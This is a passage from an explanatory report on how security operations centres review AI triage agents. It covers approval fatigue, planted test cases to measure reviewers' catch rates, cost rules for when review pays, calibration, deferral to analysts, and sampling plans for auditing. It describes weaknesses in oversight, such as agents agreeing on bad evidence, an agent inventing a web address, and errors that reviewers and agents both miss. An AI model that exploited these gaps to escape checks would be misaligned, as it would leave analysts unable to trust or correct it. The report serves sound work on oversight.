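The heaviest users thought the agent saved them 30% to 50% of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent and estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent and estimated 8 minutes by hand for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. Nobody timed the manual work, and the times for assisted tickets include interruptions, so the saving is plausible but uncertain.

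Analysts mostly either filed the draft nearly unchanged or wrote their own report. On 59 of the 108 tickets, the filed report had a similarity score of at least 95% with the draft. This could mean that the drafts were excellent or that analysts pasted them in without reading them. Analysts frequently changed verdicts and recommendations, which suggests they did read the drafts, but no independent analyst reworked the tickets to find out whether the analysts or the drafts were right.

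The known errors are too few to settle the question. Besides the malware case, the agent once invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The analyst caught this by asking where the address came from. Banstola and colleagues take such catches as a sign that analysts stayed alert. That's reasonable, but an error that both the agent and the analyst missed would not show up in the comparison of their verdicts.

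The conditions also favored caution. Managers had picked the analysts for their experience, and the analysts used the agent unofficially and at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues say that trust may change if a SOC formally adopts such a system. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### Designing the review

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, and the automated checker handles riskier actions. Anthropic reports that, among 10,000 real actions by its staff, the checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. So a filter can remove most interruptions. Anthropic didn't test whether people then review the remaining requests more carefully.

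Whether a filter helps a human reviewer catch errors probably depends on what it does with suspicious cases. If it sends them to her, errors make up a larger share of what she sees, which should help her catch them because of the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones. If it blocks them and sends her the rest, errors become even rarer in her queue.

The type of question also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People may reject a safe plan partly as a matter of taste, but the gap does suggest that they engage more with a question about what to do. For the accountant's account, a SOC could ask an analyst to approve one plan to end the session, disable the account and remove the forwarding rule. The gate would then have to limit the agent to exactly those steps, since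 one careless click would approve all three.

The review screen should show evidence, in a form the agent couldn't have written, beside the conclusion it supports. It should also list searches that returned nothing, because Tsegai's team found agents treating empty results as a sign of safety. For an action, it should show the exact command and its target before the agent's explanation. Anthropic's checker is a loose parallel. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's reasoning, so that the reasoning can't lead it to a bad decision. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its tools made the checker perform worse. The checker is a model, though, and people may respond differently.

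Singh and colleagues go further and recommend that tools hide the verdict by default during investigations and show only log excerpts and other evidence. They base this on how rarely analysts asked for verdicts, and leave testing whether hiding them improves accuracy to future work.

A confidence score can mislead analysts even when it is well calibrated, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a needless escalation, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than about a 9% chance of being an attack. A label reading "20% likely malicious" would reassure many people, even though 20% is well above that threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing a recommendation next to the score that accounts for the harm each kind of error would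 do.

The evidence is a simulation with no human participants. It assumes that analysts who see a poorly calibrated score escalate only at 70% or above, compared with 50% for analysts who see no score. A higher threshold can never reduce the number of missed attacks, so the result largely follows from that assumption. The simulation illustrates the risk but doesn't show how real analysts behave.

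Another remedy is to have the analyst record her own judgment before she sees the AI's answer. This guards against automation bias, since she can't defer to a suggestion she hasn't read. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which delaying the AI's output reduced over-reliance but risked making people rely on it too little. The delay also uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save. It makes most sense for a few high-stakes decisions or for a random sample. The sample also shows how often the analyst and the agent disagree.

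Time limits on reviewing have the least evidence behind them. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to rotate people out of the approval queue, and to base the timing on how many prompts they have reviewed as well as how many hours they have worked. But Anthropic did not test whether a break restores attention, so a SOC that adopts a limit should compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift.

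### Measuring the catch rate

A SOC can't use its approval log to calculate the share of errors its reviewers catch. The log records which outputs they rejected, but not how many of the outputs they approved contained errors. Counting errors that surface later helps a little, but still overestimates that share because some errors are never discovered.

Planted test cases avoid this problem. The team takes real mistakes from past tickets, such as a dismissed intrusion or a lockout aimed at the wrong person, changes the details, and adds them to the ordinary queue at random times. Reviewers know that the tests exist but not which cases are tests. Software outside the agent blocks any approval of a test case from taking effect, and the reviewer learns the answer afterward. A reviewer's catch rate is the number of planted errors she stops divided by the number she reviews.

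The team also needs to know how many correct outputs a reviewer rejects, because one who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but doesn't separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

A small test gives only a very rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If she stops 16 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If she stops 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. Each kind of error should also have its own rate, because a reviewer who spots every wrong lockout may still miss most wrongly closed alerts.

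Planting many errors at once would give a quicker but misleading result, because of the prevalence effect: people who meet an error in every tenth case catch a larger share of errors than people who meet one in every thousandth. One planted case per reviewer per day keeps errors fairly rare, and a team of five would reach 100 cases in 20 working days. Even this may overstate the team's catch rate if the agent's real errors are much rarer. Continuing the tests could also help reviewers stay alert, since they would always have something to find, though neither Anthropic nor Sawyer and Hancock tried this.

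Planted cases cover only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. To find others, a second analyst can rework a random sample of approved tickets from the raw evidence, without seeing the agent's draft or the first analyst's decision. Banstola and colleagues suggest something similar as a next step for their study. This rework takes as much effort as doing those tickets by hand, and the second analyst will miss some errors too, especially if the logs that would reveal them were never collected.

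## Which outputs can go without review

A SOC that has measured its reviewers' catch rate can work out whether reviewing a particular output is worth the cost.

### When a review pays for itself

The calculation compares the expected loss from one output with and without a review. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, q the reviewer's catch rate, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, only the errors that the reviewer misses do harm, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L. The SOC also pays c, the cost of the reviewer's time, and d, the expected harm from making the output wait. The review therefore saves p × q × L and costs c + d, and it pays when

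p × q × L > c + d

In the three invented cases below, q is 0.7, c is $10 and d is $5, so a review has to save more than $15.

| Output | p | L | Saving from review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete an email as phishing | 0.02 | $2,000 | $28 | Review |
| Move the email to a recoverable quarantine | 0.02 | $200 | $2.80 | Skip |
| Close an alert | 0.001 | $500,000 | $350 | Review |

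The agent is equally accurate in the first two cases, which differ only in the action it takes. A wrong quarantine does so little harm that review isn't worth the effort. In the third case the agent is wrong one-twentieth as often, but its mistakes do so much harm that the argument for review is by far the strongest of the three.

Rearranging the rule gives the highest error rate a SOC should accept without review, which is (c + d) / (q × L). This limit is about 1.1% for the deletion, 10.7% for the quarantine, and one in 23,000 for the closed alert. Few SOCs have enough well-checked cases to show that an agent meets the limit for the closed alert.

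### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes reject correct outputs, and the rule ignores the harm this does. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct deletions, and each malicious email left in place costs an average of $500. That adds an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.05 × $500, or $24.50. The net saving in the first case falls from $28 to $3.50, and the review no longer pays.

If the catch rate is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, instead of 70%, reviewing the deletion saves only $5.44, so under the rule, the review should be skipped. This doesn't mean the agent should delete email unsupervised, because the expected loss without review is still about $40 per deletion. The rule only compares this review with no review. A SOC in that position would do better to improve the review or switch to the quarantine.

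For urgent containment, $5 underestimates the harm from delay. If an intruder does $40 of expected damage while a request to disable the accountant's account waits for review, a review that saves $28 isn't worth the delay. The agent could act at once and an analyst could check afterward, but any wrong lockout would then stay in force until the analyst reviewed it.

The $500,000 in the third case applies only if the SOC had no other chance to notice the attack. If other alerts would expose 95% of such attacks, the expected loss from a wrong closure is $25,000 and the review saves $17.50, barely more than it costs.

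The rule also treats each output separately, but an agent can close a thousand alerts wrongly for the same reason. A review that uncovers that reason is worth far more than the formula's estimate. When a SOC has more worthwhile reviews than its analysts can do, it should start with those that save the most per minute of work.

### Estimating the chance of an error

For closed alerts, p is the share that were really attacks. Published tests usually emphasize a different number, the share of attacks that the system closed. AIDA, the sixth design that Tsegai and colleagues tested, missed 3.1% of attack alerts, but only 0.7% of its closures were wrong because most alerts were harmless.

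The share of wrong closures depends heavily on how common attacks are. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in that test, but only about 0.01% at the supercomputing center in Illinois. If AIDA still missed 3.1% of attacks there, about three closures in a million would be wrong. Reviewing a closure would then save about $1 on average, even if a missed attack cost $500,000, so the SOC could skip the review. Whether closures need review therefore depends on the queue, and a SOC can't take p from a benchmark.

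An average p also doesn't show which outputs are risky. To sort them, a SOC needs a score for each output, and the score has to be calibrated to serve as a probability. To check calibration, the team collects outputs with known answers, groups them by stated confidence, and counts how many in each group were right. If an agent gave 95% confidence on 500 outputs and got 400 right, p for that group is 0.20, not 0.05. The team can then fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. Chowdhury and Tanvir used an S-shaped curve for one classifier and, for another, a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls.

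Calibration applies only to the mix of cases the team measured it on. If a classifier were calibrated on data in which half the records are attacks, then used on a network where 0.01% are, an alert it scored at 90% would be a real attack about 0.09% of the time, even if nothing else had changed. A calibrated score can also be useless. A system that gave every alert at the supercomputing center a 0.01% chance of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish attacks from other alerts.

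A language model's stated confidence needs this testing more than most scores. The model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that answers marked 0.95 are right 95% of the time. In an example from Tsegai and colleagues, an agent found seven successful logins to one mail account within three minutes and classed them as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The alert was harmless. All seven logins came from one address inside the network, with no failed attempts, which fits a mail program that keeps reconnecting. One example can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that a model can give a high confidence score to a weak argument. The team has to repeat the test after changing the model or the agent's instructions, because either change can shift the scores.

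### Second opinions

Another way to find likely errors is to run several checks and send a person the cases where the checks disagree. This works only if the checks make mistakes on different cases.

In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, asking a model to review its own verdicts made them less accurate overall. When the model critiqued its verdicts, it corrected 16 wrong ones but changed 79 right ones to wrong. When it wrote questions to check them, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. Running the whole investigation three times and taking the majority verdict was little better, and still missed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

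Combining different designs helped more. A SOC that closed an alert only when all five original designs agreed to close it would have missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts (11.6%) and sent 27% of all alerts to a person. The best single design missed 40.4% of attack alerts. Based on their individual miss rates, all five designs would have missed only about 9 of the same attack alerts if they had failed independently. The overlap was probably larger because they shared a model and a set of search tools.

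In AIDA, the agent that challenges a verdict sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and a third agent decides. The third agent correctly overturned 31 verdicts, but all 31 were false alarms, so the check saved analysts work but caught no missed attacks. The challenging agent also rates the strength of its objection from 0 to 1. It gave a rating of 0.2 or lower for all seven attack alerts that AIDA missed, so sending a person the strongly disputed cases would have caught none of them.

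A missed attack in a second test suggests why agents can agree and still be wrong. The first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. All three agents then agreed on the basis of that one search. A second check would be more independent if it ran its own searches, preferably in different logs. Until a SOC has tested such a check, agreement between agents is a weak reason to skip human review, though disagreement is still a good reason to call in a person.

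### Setting the threshold

Somebody still has to choose the score below which alerts close without a person. Chowdhury and Tanvir derive it from costs. If a missed attack costs C_FN and a needless escalation costs C_FP, closing an alert with attack probability p has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The two are equal at

p = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

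With a ratio of ten to one, this gives the 9% threshold mentioned earlier.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested this approach on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset for intrusion detection. With one of their two classifiers, missed attacks fell from 27,400 at the conventional threshold of 50% to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. With the other, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286. The comparison changed the threshold and the calibration together, so this large gain can't be credited to calibration. A third safeguard, which escalates alerts scored between 45% and 55%, had no effect because those alerts were already above the 9% threshold. They also designed a study with 40 participants, including 15 practitioners, but left it for future work.

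A SOC that doesn't trust the agent's scores as probabilities can set the threshold from past results instead. It scores alerts that have known outcomes and weren't used to build the agent, then finds the highest threshold at which acceptably few attacks would have been closed. It then tests that threshold on a later set of alerts, because the threshold that performs best on one set does so partly by luck.

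Conformal risk control adds a margin for that luck. Suppose the SOC wants to miss no more than a share α of attacks, and has n past attack alerts with scores. For each possible threshold, it counts k, the number of those attacks that would have been closed. It then picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 past attacks and a limit of 2%, k can be at most 3. With fewer than 49 past attacks, even k = 0 fails the test, so the SOC can't close any alerts automatically under this rule. A limit of 0.1% would require at least 999 past attacks. The method works with any score, calibrated or not, although a poor score will produce a threshold that closes very few alerts.

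The guarantee holds only on average, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and only if future attacks resemble past ones. The old and new attacks must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. That assumption breaks if the company adds a detection rule or changes its software, if an unfamiliar kind of attack appears, or if an attacker shapes his activity to score low.

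The formula is also unreliable when alerts repeat. Of the 225 attack alerts that Tsegai's team used, 187 came from a single rule that fires when a web server rejects a request, so most of them describe parts of the same scan. Entering 225 into the formula would greatly exaggerate how much the SOC knows about attacks in general. AIDA's overall miss rate of 3.1% could mislead in the same way, because AIDA missed all three alerts from one rarer kind of scan and one of the two that recorded an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but they include the ones a SOC would least want to miss.

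### Deferring to a person

The idea of letting a system decline to answer goes back to work by Chow in 1970, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a dataset for research on deferral, describes the simplest version, in which the system estimates its uncertainty about each case and passes on any case where that uncertainty is above a threshold.

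The alerts a system doesn't judge can be the ones that matter most. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) tested an older system, DeepCase, on a public alert dataset. DeepCase gives no verdict when an alert is too unlike those it has seen. It left an average of 8,558 out of 127,152 alerts unscored, and three quarters of the unscored alerts belonged to attacks. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, a SOC would have missed about 5% of attack alerts if it sent the unscored alerts to analysts, and 33% if it treated them as harmless.

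The system's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which cases a person should review, because the person may be no better able to judge them. Learning to defer also considers how well the person would do. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines the total loss as the machine's loss on the cases it keeps plus the person's loss on the cases it hands over. Training to reduce that total teaches the system to hand over a case when the person is likely to do better. The student-run network tunnels in Banstola's study would be worth handing to an analyst, but an alert whose logs have been lost might not be, since the analyst would also have to guess.

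This makes the system depend on who is at work. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* warns that a model trained jointly with its deferral rule will be weakest on the cases it would normally hand over. If no analyst is available at 3 a.m., it has to decide those cases itself. Most methods also assume people are equally reliable at all times. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, propose one that follows each person's recent results, which they tested on images, medical diagnosis and hate speech, but not on security alerts. The system also gets human answers only for the cases it deferred, and gets them late (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026). It learns nothing from its own wrong closures unless someone checks a sample of them.

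*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of learning to defer for SOCs that keeps adjusting as analysts respond. Four classifiers rate an alert's severity, and a separate model decides whether to accept the rating or ask an analyst. The analyst's answer determines whether the model is rewarded or penalized for that decision. The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who could spend 48 minutes of each hour on reviews.

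On one public dataset, accuracy on critical alerts rose from 84.1% with the classifiers alone to 97.7% with the deferral model. The model also sent the analyst 37% fewer alerts than a fixed confidence threshold did. On the other dataset, accuracy on critical alerts reportedly rose from 62.4% to 100%, but the analyst's time ran out so often that the model processed only 10% of all alerts and 63% of the critical ones. The rest kept their original ratings, so accuracy across all critical alerts was about 86%. That is still a clear improvement, but the simulated analyst never made a mistake, because her answers came from the datasets' labels.

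### Results from a working SOC

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset had tested a system in production.

AACT is one of the few systems with results from live use. The security company Sophos runs it in a SOC that monitors many customers' networks. It is a conventional classifier, not a language model. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts investigated alerts of the same type, and alerts about the same user or machine, over the past day, week and month. It combines these rates with a few other facts into a score. If the score is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before an analyst sees it.

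Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Sophos sent analysts a sample of every type of alert that AACT would otherwise have closed. The false negative rate estimated from this sample was 1.36%, which Turcotte and colleagues translate into less than one wrong closure per customer per week.

The 1.36% appears to be the share of alerts worth investigating that AACT closed, so it isn't p. If about 13% of live alerts were worth investigating, as in the six months of data that Turcotte and colleagues analyzed, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts, or 0.3% of its closures. With the catch rate and costs used earlier, reviewing each closure would pay only if a wrong one cost more than about $7,000 on average. If a missed incident costs $500,000, at least one in 70 wrong closures would have to lead to a missed incident for review to pay.

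The true proportion may well be lower. Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases, the events behind the missed alerts also triggered other alerts, which AACT passed to analysts. They don't say how many cases they followed, so the average loss is unknown. But this is the best evidence so far that a SOC can leave many routine closures unreviewed, as long as it keeps checking a sample.

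### Agreement with analysts and correctness

Sophos's error rate measures how often AACT disagreed with analysts. If AACT and the analyst checking the sample both mistook an attack for routine activity, the closure counted as correct. Both missed incidents arose this way, because analysts had mislabeled alerts and AACT followed those labels. According to Turcotte and colleagues, customers report most wrong labels, and Sophos corrects them before it next trains the model. But the live scores use analysts' decisions within minutes, before anyone has had time to object. The remedy proposed for future work is to give more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts share.

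Tests on staged attacks measure correctness more directly than agreement with analysts does, because the researchers know which events belonged to the attack. However, these tests cover only the attacks somebody staged. A SOC needs both kinds of test. High agreement shows that an agent can do the analysts' routine work much as they do, mistakes included, while staged attacks can reveal mistakes that the agent and the analysts share.

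Analysts also change their decisions for good reasons. An alert about a hostile address may need escalating one month and be harmless the next, once the firewall blocks it. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a triage agent designed to keep up with such changes. A language model writes triage instructions based on 100 recent alerts of one type and revises them repeatedly. The software accepts a version only if the agent, using those instructions, escalates all the alerts in that set that analysts escalated. If no version passes, people continue to triage that type of alert.

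The software had required a perfect record on past alerts, so Chen and colleagues tested the instructions on 150 later alerts for each of four types, all recorded in a large company's SOC. For three types, the agent again escalated everything that analysts had, but for the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs running on computers, it escalated only 80.7% of the 60 threats.

The three perfect results are also less certain than they look, since they rest on 66, 19 and 5 threats. An agent that misses 40% of threats would still catch five out of five about 8% of the time. The agent's caution also left more harmless alerts open. For alerts about stolen password data, it closed about 90% of the harmless ones in the set used to write the instructions, but only about 47% in the later set. This is the safer way to fail, because it gives analysts extra work but doesn't hide threats. Like AACT's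 error rate, these figures measure agreement with analysts, whose decisions were used as the correct answers.

### What benchmarks can tell a SOC

Results on public data vary too much for a SOC to base a threshold on them. *CT0* (2026) presents a model built for security data and reports that it did poorly at ranking groups of alerts by priority. Reviewers could look at about a quarter of the groups, and that quarter contained only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. A random choice would have included about 25%, and ranking the groups by number of alerts captured 42.4%.

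On the same public dataset, Turcotte and colleagues found that AACT closed 95% of alerts and missed 9.0% of those linked to attacks. Its results probably differed from those of the *CT0* model mainly because it had more information. *CT0* received only the type of alert and a rough count, while AACT also received simulated analysts' verdicts on similar alerts, which arrived within 16 minutes and were always correct. A simple rule based on how often those analysts had recently called each type of alert malicious missed 12.4%, so recent verdicts accounted for most of AACT's performance.

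Language models have had mixed results. Rieger, Shah and colleagues found in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* that the models they tested had low precision when ranking alerts by priority, meaning many of the alerts the models marked as urgent were not.

The choice of model can matter as much as the design around it. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five openly available models on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. Llama 3.1 8B caught 9% of the attack alerts and GPT-OSS 120B caught 61%. Gemma4 31B caught all of them, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B, one of the two smallest, caught 93% with almost no false alarms, the same as GPT-4.1. All of these models are weaker than the best available in late 2026, which may well make fewer mistakes. But size did not predict performance in this test,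 and a model's general reputation may not either. A SOC that gives its agent a new model should therefore treat p as unknown and restore the reviews it had dropped until it has remeasured the error rate.

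## Moving from checking every output to checking a sample

Sophos could leave most of AACT's closures unread because analysts kept checking a sample. A SOC that still checks all its agent's outputs can do the same, but it first needs to know how long a good record must be to justify fewer checks, and how soon a sample would show that the agent had become worse.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose an analyst checks n outputs and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

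(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. So 300 checks with no errors support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no serious complications from keyhole operations. None of the published series they examined included a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the series were small, so the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

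The bound is the highest error rate consistent with the record, so an agent with 300 clean checks may have a true error rate well below 1%. An agent that makes one error can still meet the 1% bound, but it needs about 475 checks instead of 300 because the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule of three assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If she catches only a share q of them, the upper bound on the error rate after n clean checks becomes 3/(q × n). After 300 clean checks, the bound is about 1.4% at a catch rate of 70%, and about 7.4% at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. It is just as important that the checks are independent, because 300 correct closures of alerts from one scan are closer to a single check than to 300.

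The team should also decide in advance how many outputs to check. If it instead waits for 300 correct outputs in a row, even a mediocre agent will eventually produce them. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time takes, on average, about 1,940 outputs to produce such a run.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a way around this, with tests that stay valid however often the auditor looks at the results. Each check works as a bet against the claim that the agent is too error-prone. In a simple version for a 1% limit, the team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by about 1.008 for each correct output and by 0.2 for each error, and relaxes its checks if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. An agent with no errors needs about 370 correct outputs to reach it, and one with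 a single error needs about 570. That seems a small amount of checking in exchange for being able to look at the results every day.

A similar problem arises when a team uses the same cases to choose a review policy and to test it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one set of cases to choose the policy that meets a reliability target with the least human review, then testing that policy unchanged on a separate set. The paper applies this method to 16 AI systems that audited patient records, with a clinician reviewing some of the answers. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with a clinician's help, the first needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. The amount of review a system needs therefore depends on whether the policy can pick out its mistakes, as well as on its accuracy.

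### Separate samples for rare and severe errors

A single random sample of closed alerts gives a team very little information about missed attacks. If an agent closed every alert at the supercomputing center in Illinois, where about 0.01% were linked to true attacks, a random sample of 300 closures would contain no true attack about 97% of the time. The team could then correctly report an error rate below 1%, even though the agent had missed every attack. The team would have to check about 30,000 closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

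A stratified audit takes a separate sample from each group of outputs, so that errors in a small but important group are less likely to be missed. In a hypothetical example, an agent closes 10,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are high-severity, and 10 of those 100 closures are wrong. A random sample of 300 closures would include about three high-severity ones, and would miss all 10 errors roughly three times in four. A careful reviewer who checked all 100 high-severity closures and 200 of the others would find all 10 errors with the same number of checks.

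Alert type needs the same treatment as severity, because an agent can be excellent at handling phishing alerts and poor at handling stolen-password alerts. To estimate the overall error rate, the team has to count each error found in the 200 routine checks about 50 times, since each check represents about 50 closures, and count each high-severity error once.

Rare alert types provide little evidence even when the sample is stratified. If an alert type appears twice a month, 300 checks would take more than 12 years. The team can keep reviewing every output for those alerts, which takes little time, and use staged attacks to find out what the agent misses.

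### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The rule of three can tell a team when to start sampling, but not when to stop. Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, published a plan in 1943 that covers both, for inspecting goods on a production line. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets it out in two steps, which for an agent would be:

1. Check every output until i in a row are correct.
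2. Then check only a random fraction f of outputs. When a check finds an error, return to step 1.

With a constant error rate p, the full-checking step lasts for an average of u outputs and the sampling step for an average of v, where

u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i) and v = 1 / (f × p)

The team checks all of the first group and a fraction f of the second, so the average share checked is (u + f × v) / (u + v). This simplifies to

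F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

With i = 100 and f = 0.1, and with reviewers who find and correct every error they see, the plan behaves like this:

| Agent's error rate | Average share checked | Outputs still wrong after checking | Average number of outputs before sampling finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 500 |
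| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 200 |

Under this plan, the team checks a bad agent's outputs far more often than a good one's, without needing to know the error rate. The share of outputs still wrong after checking peaks at about 1.1%, when the agent's error rate is near 2%. At higher error rates the share falls because the team is checking most of the work. These figures are long-run averages. In simulations by Mayureesawan, the formulas for them were very good approximations for runs of at least 2,000 items, which a small SOC could take weeks to reach.

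The last column gives the delay before the team notices a decline. If an agent's error rate jumps to 5% during sampling, it produces an average of 200 outputs before a check finds an error. By then it has made about 10 errors, nine of which have gone through unchecked. (That number depends only on f, because one error in 10 gets checked whatever the error rate.) To be 95% sure of noticing the decline, a SOC must allow for about 600 outputs, or six days at 100 a day.

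The delay is much longer for missed attacks. At an error rate of 0.1%, an average of 10,000 outputs would pass before the SOC found one. Dodge's plan therefore suits fairly common, moderately costly mistakes such as wrong quarantines, but it is a poor safeguard against rare mistakes such as dismissing a real intrusion.

The calculations also assume perfect inspectors. If a careless reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, a 5% error rate looks like 0.68%, so the plan would check about 18% of outputs instead of 95%. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), an industrial standard based on an old US military one, covers what to do when a second inspector finds a defect that the first one passed. A SOC could similarly have a second analyst recheck some of the first one's work.

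Another assumption is that errors are independent and equally likely at all times. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the share of bad items without this assumption, but the limit is looser. The worst case is a process that works perfectly during full checking and fails completely as soon as sampling starts. With i = 100 and f = 0.1, that means 100 good outputs, then an average of 10 bad ones, of which only the last is caught. Nine out of 110 outputs, or 8.2%, would be uncaught errors. An agent's errors do come in bursts, for example when a company installs new software and the agent misreads every alert about it, but Hryniewicz notes the criticism that only an "evil demon" would produce the worst case. The real figure for a SOC probably lies between 1.1% and 8.2%.

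The sample must also be random, and software should choose it, because analysts may avoid the slow, confusing outputs where errors are most likely.

Returning to full checking after one error can be disruptive. A SOC with 500 outputs a day and five minutes per check would go from about four hours of checking a day to about 42. Dodge and a colleague later published a gentler version, in which inspectors keep sampling after one error and return to full inspection only if they find another soon afterward. In a further version, they also check the next four items immediately after the first error, to catch a sudden decline. The gentler rule seems reasonable for mislabeled tickets, but a single dismissed intrusion is reason enough to go back to checking every output of that type.

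### How SOCs sample today

No SOC appears to have published an account of using Dodge's plan. The companies that have described their programs inspect work in batches, mostly with methods from ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured goods.

The most detailed account, *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021), concerns human analysts. It describes how the security company Expel inspected a random sample of its analysts' work every day, with separate samples for alerts, investigations and incidents. In its illustrative figures, inspectors looked at 20 of about 500 alerts, and the day passed if they found no more than four defects. By a binomial calculation, a day on which 10% of the alerts had defects would pass about 96% of the time. One day's sample can therefore reveal only a very high defect rate, but a month of samples, about 600 checks, would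 give a fairly good estimate of the rate.

Wirespeed, which sells automated handling of security alerts, comes closer to Dodge's second step. According to Reynolds in *AQL*, the company samples cases at regular intervals and tolerates up to 2.5% major defects and 4% minor ones, but no missed escalations. One missed escalation in the sample sends every case from that period to manual review. This review covers past cases, whereas Dodge's plan tightens the checks on future outputs. A SOC would benefit from doing both, since the same fault has probably affected earlier cases and will affect later ones. Reynolds doesn't mention a required run of correct outputs before sampling resumes.

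Tevet writes in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that analysts at Intezer, another vendor, review a random 5% of all alerts the company's AI processes, with a margin of error of less than 2%. That margin is small enough for measuring overall accuracy, but if true attacks were as rare as they are at the supercomputing center, an AI could miss all of them and stay well within it.

Expel has since argued for dropping random samples, suggesting in *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* that AI tools can now check 100% of the work against a set of criteria. These tools could find skipped steps and missing evidence. But a SOC would still need people to check a random sample, including outputs that the AI checker passed, because Tsegai's team found that AI agents can all accept the same bad evidence.

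### From a silent trial to an audit

A new agent has no track record, so a SOC has to build one without relying on the agent. The safest start is a silent trial, in which the agent works on live alerts but can't change anything, and analysts don't see its answers. *AgentSOC* (2026), which describes a prototype for automating SOC work, says a similar dry-run mode with full logging is essential for adoption by large organizations.

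In a silent trial, the agent and an analyst assess each alert independently. A third person settles their disagreements and also reworks some of the cases where they agreed, since both may have been wrong. The trial adds little work because analysts would have handled those alerts anyway.

Testing reviews on saved runs works better for findings than for containment. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish reviews that only accept or escalate a finished answer from interventions that change what happens next. A team can test different versions of the first kind on saved runs, but has to run or simulate the process to test the second. For example, a log can show that the agent would have disabled an accountant's account at 3:14, but not what the intruder would have done next or who would have gone unpaid.

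In the second stage, the agent proposes real actions and an analyst approves each one. This tests whether the actions work, but the approvals are weaker evidence than the results of the silent trial because the analyst sees the agent's answer before giving her own. The team can correct for this by planting errors and measuring how many she catches.

The agent then acts without approval, and people check a random sample of its actions soon afterward. The last stage is a periodic audit. If the audit is monthly, a mistake can last a month before anyone looks at it, so this stage suits only actions that someone could still reverse by then.

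Teams often rely on impressions to decide when to move between stages. Banstola and colleagues offered their agent to other analysts once the two researchers felt comfortable relying on it to close tickets. That was reasonable for an agent that could only read data, but an agent that can lock people out should meet a numerical standard.

### Testing "one clean quarter"

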